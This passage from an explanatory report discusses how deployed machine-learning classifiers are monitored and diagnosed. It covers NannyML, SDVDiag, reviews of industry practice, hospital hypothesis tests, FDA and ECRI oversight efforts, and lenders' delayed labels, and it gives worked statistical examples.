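NannyML demonstrates the workflow on car-loan records that it had altered to make a classifier fail. The estimated F1 score set off alerts from late March, but the estimated AUROC did not, so the choice of measure can determine whether diagnosis starts. When NannyML searched for a cause, it found that the relations between inputs had changed sharply in mid-February. Car values had risen, and more borrowers had paid off an earlier loan. NannyML attributes the fall in performance to several features that changed together, but it links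 them to the fall only by timing, and they changed more than a month before the F1 alerts. The company does advise checking the explanation with other departments before acting.

NannyML's performance estimates miss concept shift, so the hospital's new treatment would never trigger the search for a cause. Even if the search did start, it would not find the cause, because it compares only inputs. Regularly checking a few labelled cases would remedy this weakness.

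### A parallel from vehicle software

Engineers use the same arrangement to find faults in software that has no classifier. In *SDVDiag*, Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a diagnostic system for connected vehicles and tested it on an automated parking service made up of seven programs. If a program behaves abnormally for at least five seconds, the system prompts an engineer to confirm the alarm. It then searches for the cause in a graph of how the programs affect one another, starting from the program with the strongest sustained anomaly.

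In the test, the team gave the map program an oversized map. This slowed the control program, so requests piled up in the parking program, whose memory use set off the alarm. The search went back two steps from that alarm and correctly ranked the map program's memory use as the most likely cause.

Only the final search runs after the alarm. The system continuously updates its graph from the last 10 to 15 minutes of data, so much of the diagnostic computation runs even when there is no alarm. This lets the search start immediately, with a graph that reflects the current fault. The team tested the full sequence on only one fault, and they note that the diagnosis can be no better than the detector that triggers it.

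## How hospitals, banks and companies monitor deployed models

Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on stored data. There is much less evidence about what operators use in practice and how well it works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources on monitoring in practice.

### A review of practice

The team searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 results from Google. They kept 60 of 7,186 results and found another 34 sources by following citations. Of the 94 sources, 37 are academic papers, 39 are websites of monitoring tools, and most of the rest are preprints. The team left out methods that practitioners had neither built nor used, even if they performed well on benchmark data.

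Tool websites are the largest group of sources, so the counts are better evidence of what vendors offer than of what hospitals or banks use. More than half of the sources cover generative AI, such as chatbots, and 38 cover only that.

Of the 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring method or tool. The table shows what evidence they give that it works.

| Evidence | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
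| Test on a public data set | 11 |
| Test on a private data set | 11 |
| Controlled study with users | 2 |
| Evaluation in a live system | 9 |

Most of the 45 sources without an evaluation are tool websites. The vendor Superwise reports monitoring more than 10 billion predictions, which shows that customers use the product but not how many accuracy drops it has caught. Only one source lists healthcare as an evaluation setting and three list finance, though others tested across several sectors at once.

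Even an evaluation in a live system can leave the detection rate unknown. Suppose a company investigates 20 alarms and confirms 15 real drops in accuracy. If the monitor missed five drops, it detected 75% of them, and if it missed 45, it detected 25%. The company can estimate the number of missed drops only if it also labels cases from periods without an alarm.

The sources in the review most often describe monitoring running costs and speed, changes in inputs, safety, and changes in predictions. Only two explicitly mention monitoring for concept shift. Coverage is better than that count suggests, because the review counts predictive performance separately, and measuring performance against true labels can also catch a concept shift. The lack of dedicated monitoring matters most where labels arrive late, because performance can't be measured this way until they do.

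### Why diagnosis is still mostly manual

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages and record how much of each stage is automatic.

| Stage | Typical work | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Choose measures, reference data and thresholds | Mostly manual, with some help for reference data and thresholds |
| Observe | Collect inputs, predictions and logs | Mostly partial |
| Detect | Compare current data with a reference or threshold | Mostly full |
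| Notify | Send alerts, write reports, show dashboards | Full for alerts, less for the rest |
| Analyse | Search for the cause | Manual or partial |
| Respond | Block an output or retrain the model | Full for blocking, full or partial for retraining |

The fifth stage is diagnosis. The sources describe fewer techniques for it than for detection. Usually a person reads through the logs. Comparing groups of cases, or examining which features affect the predictions most, is much less common. A system that retrains automatically after an alarm may skip diagnosis, and in the hospital example it could retrain the classifier on faulty records from the broken laboratory link.

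Diagnosis is also harder if the monitor covers only part of the system. The broken link is in the data-preparation software, but the mistakes appear in the classifier's predictions, so engineers who monitor only the predictions have to find the connection themselves. The review divides a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, AI agents, computing infrastructure, and the application where people use the predictions. No source covers all five, and only eight cover four. However, the agent layer exists only in generative systems, so a monitor for an ordinary classifier could cover at most four.

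The problems the review lists include badly set thresholds, which cause alert fatigue; generic monitors that teams have to rebuild for each system; a lack of accepted standards; and technical measures that do not reliably predict business results. One of its recommendations is to check whether substitute signals, such as a change in the mix of predictions, track performance.

### Alert rules written by hand

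*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how monitors can use information from outside the model. It reports that engineers often base alert rules on their own judgement, such as a rule that sends an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. They may record the reasons only in chat messages or personal notes, so other teams can't easily reuse or question the rule.

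Such a rule raises false alarms much more often when there are few cases. Suppose 20% of accounts are premium, and the alert goes off if the share in a batch is below 18% or above 22%. This happens by chance about 43% of the time with 200 accounts in a batch, and about 2% of the time with 2,000. A rule that works for a large customer base could therefore be useless for a small one.

When an alert goes off, the model's own data may not be enough to explain it. Leest and colleagues give the example of a website that uses a model to predict which customers will leave. The logs show a sudden drop in page visits by younger users, which could have three causes.

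| Possible cause | Where to look | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A marketing campaign has temporarily brought in older shoppers | Campaign calendar | Wait |
| A competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave | Market news | Retrain |
| A change in the data format has corrupted the logs | Pipeline error logs and the age of stored values | Repair the pipeline |

A statistical test on page visits would give the same result in all three cases. Engineers interviewed in earlier studies said that reconstructing the state of the system after an alert was slow, manual work. A calendar of campaigns and software changes might save them more time than a more sensitive test would.

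### The case for hypothesis tests in hospitals

Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for monitoring after deployment. That figure counts plans, so it does not show how many tools hospitals actually monitor. They describe current checks as often manual and sporadic, and argue that formal hypothesis tests should become standard.

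For performance, the proposed test compares accuracy before deployment, M₀, with accuracy now, M₁. If τ is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate, the two hypotheses are

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ
H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ.

The hospital raises an alarm only if it can reject H₀ from the data. This limits the chance of a false alarm, but a check on few patients can miss a harmful rise in error. Suppose the tolerance is two percentage points and the hospital compares 200 recent patients with its 1,000 reference patients, on whom the classifier's error rate was 8%. At a 5% significance level, the hospital needs at least 28 mistakes among the recent patients to reject H₀. It would detect the rise to 16% caused by the new treatment about 80% of the time. It would detect the rise to 11% caused by sicker patients only about 11% of the time, although that rise also exceeds the tolerance.

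The paper also proposes tests for changes in the data. Its test for concept shift compares the joint distribution of inputs and labels before and after deployment, and assumes that the distribution of inputs has not changed. If it has, the test can signal a concept shift even when the relationship between inputs and labels is the same, for example when sicker patients arrive. Oda's two-axis monitor is designed to avoid this mistake.

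A hospital that runs such tests for many features, patient groups and performance measures will also get more false alarms. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the expected proportion of alarms that are false, even if the hospital keeps testing indefinitely.

Besides the scarcity of labels, they leave other problems open. Tests on data with many inputs can need large samples, and it is hard to find the patient groups that a drop in accuracy affects. To find these groups, they suggest using clinical and demographic details that the classifier does not receive.

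### The FDA's questions and the replies

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how people measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. One question was "What triggers the need for additional assessments and more intensive evaluation?" Others asked how to define and respond to a drop in performance, and how to balance automated monitoring with expert review. The agency was particularly interested in methods that hospitals already use at scale.

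The request was for discussion only and set no requirements. It used "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" interchangeably. Any later rule would need to distinguish them, because monitoring the inputs alone can miss concept drift.

The comment period ended on 1 December 2025. Industry groups replied that manufacturers could monitor devices with their existing quality controls, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. These controls include collecting feedback, handling complaints, dealing with faulty products and making improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, also favoured this approach.

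Complaints work well for failures that people notice. But the extra needless warnings after the hospital's new treatment look like the ones doctors were already used to, so only a count would reveal the increase. A manufacturer could add such a count to its existing quality system, so the industry's position is compatible with good monitoring. However, the general activities in that list do not specify how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable or how quickly the manufacturer should detect it.

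The American Hospital Association (AHA) pointed out that the FDA's tool for reporting problems has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and suggested adding fields for an algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it now serves. The AHA also suggested matching the monitoring to the device's risk, from periodic checks to constant surveillance. The American Medical Informatics Association also supported continuous monitoring and data sharing between institutions, according to its *Washington Download* (2025).

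In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, seeking views on monitoring them after they go on sale (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has also made guidance on AI a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

### ECRI's contract

ECRI, a US healthcare safety nonprofit, has a contract with the FDA to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the work at a conference on 18 November 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI (2026) announced the work on 3 December.

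*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a nationwide system that monitors clinical AI in real time, a more ambitious project than Schabacker described. According to Yesil, ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse over 12 months of data, and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. Unless hospitals can supply records from earlier use, the first full year of results would not be available until about 2028. It is not clear how many of the more than 1,600 FDA-authorised AI devices the project will cover.

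Pooling data from many hospitals would make it easier to detect a problem that affects all of them. Suppose 40 hospitals each label 25 random cases a month for a device with an error rate of 8%. The standard error of the estimated rate is 5.4 percentage points for one hospital but only 0.9 for all 40 together. But pooling can hide a fault at a single hospital. If the error rate doubles at one hospital, the overall rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. The project would need to track both the overall rate and each hospital's rate, so each hospital would still need enough labels of its own.

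ECRI has also extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI. Clinicians report incidents in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error, and ECRI investigates and shares its findings with them. Such reports can reveal a dangerous kind of mistake and may show how it happened. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because ten reports might come from 100 uses of a tool or from 100,000.

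Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions: overriding a device immediately, suspending its use across a unit, and returning it to service. The University of Michigan made the second decision when it paused its sepsis alerts. If a hospital settles who makes these decisions only after an alarm, a faulty classifier stays in use longer.

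Human review may not be a reliable safeguard unless someone checks that it works. A hospital may require a clinician to look at every X-ray that software has read, but it cannot tell from a brief look how often the clinician would catch a serious mistake. If reviewers tend to accept the software's answer, their agreement is also weak evidence that the answer is correct.

### What lenders cannot observe

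Banks wait a long time for labels. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a month and needs a year to find out whether a borrower repays. If its classifier starts to fail in January, the lender gets the first complete set of outcomes the following January, after making another 12,000 decisions.

Even then, the lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approved. Suppose it approved 700 of one month's 1,000 applicants and 35 of them defaulted. The classifier was right about the other 665. Its accuracy was 96.5% if all 300 rejected applicants would have defaulted and 66.5% if all would have repaid, and waiting longer does not narrow this range.

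The lender could narrow the range by approving a few rejected applicants at random. If it lent to 30 of the 300 and 18 repaid, it would estimate that the classifier was wrong about 180 of the 300 and that its accuracy was 78.5%, with a standard error of about 2.7 points. The lender would lose money on the other 12 loans, so this audit costs more than having an expert check records.

Monitoring without labels is not enough. Solozobov's label-free monitors all missed a pure concept shift in the Lending Club loans, where the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changed but the inputs' distribution did not. The shift was artificial, so the tests do not show how often real lenders face one.

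Once the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 72 of the AI Act will require providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life. High-risk systems include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not software that detects financial fraud.

### Live systems and stored data

Most of the hospital evidence comes from replays, in which researchers feed past records to a classifier as if they were new. Subasri and colleagues simulated deployment in Toronto this way, and the D3M hospital study also used past records. Wong and colleagues studied a system in use, but only counted its alerts. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier review of monitoring in healthcare by Andersen and colleagues, which also found little empirical evidence or practical guidance.

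In a replay, researchers know the correct labels, so they can count missed drops as well as false alarms. They can also compare several monitors on the same cases and imitate some of the difficulties of live use, such as the late labels in the music-streaming test.

But a replay of records from before deployment can't show how acting on the predictions changes outcomes. Suppose the hospital's classifier correctly warns about 160 patients who would otherwise die, and doctors respond and save 40 of them. Those 40 warnings now count as wrong predictions, so measured accuracy falls from 92% to 88%. With a tolerance of two points, a monitor that uses true outcomes could raise an alarm even though accuracy fell because the classifier helped doctors save patients.

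A replay also leaves out the staff who respond to alarms. It can measure how many cases pass before an alarm, but not whether anyone reads it, how long staff take to find the cause, or whether they choose the right repair. To measure those, a hospital would have to record what happens after each alarm in live use.
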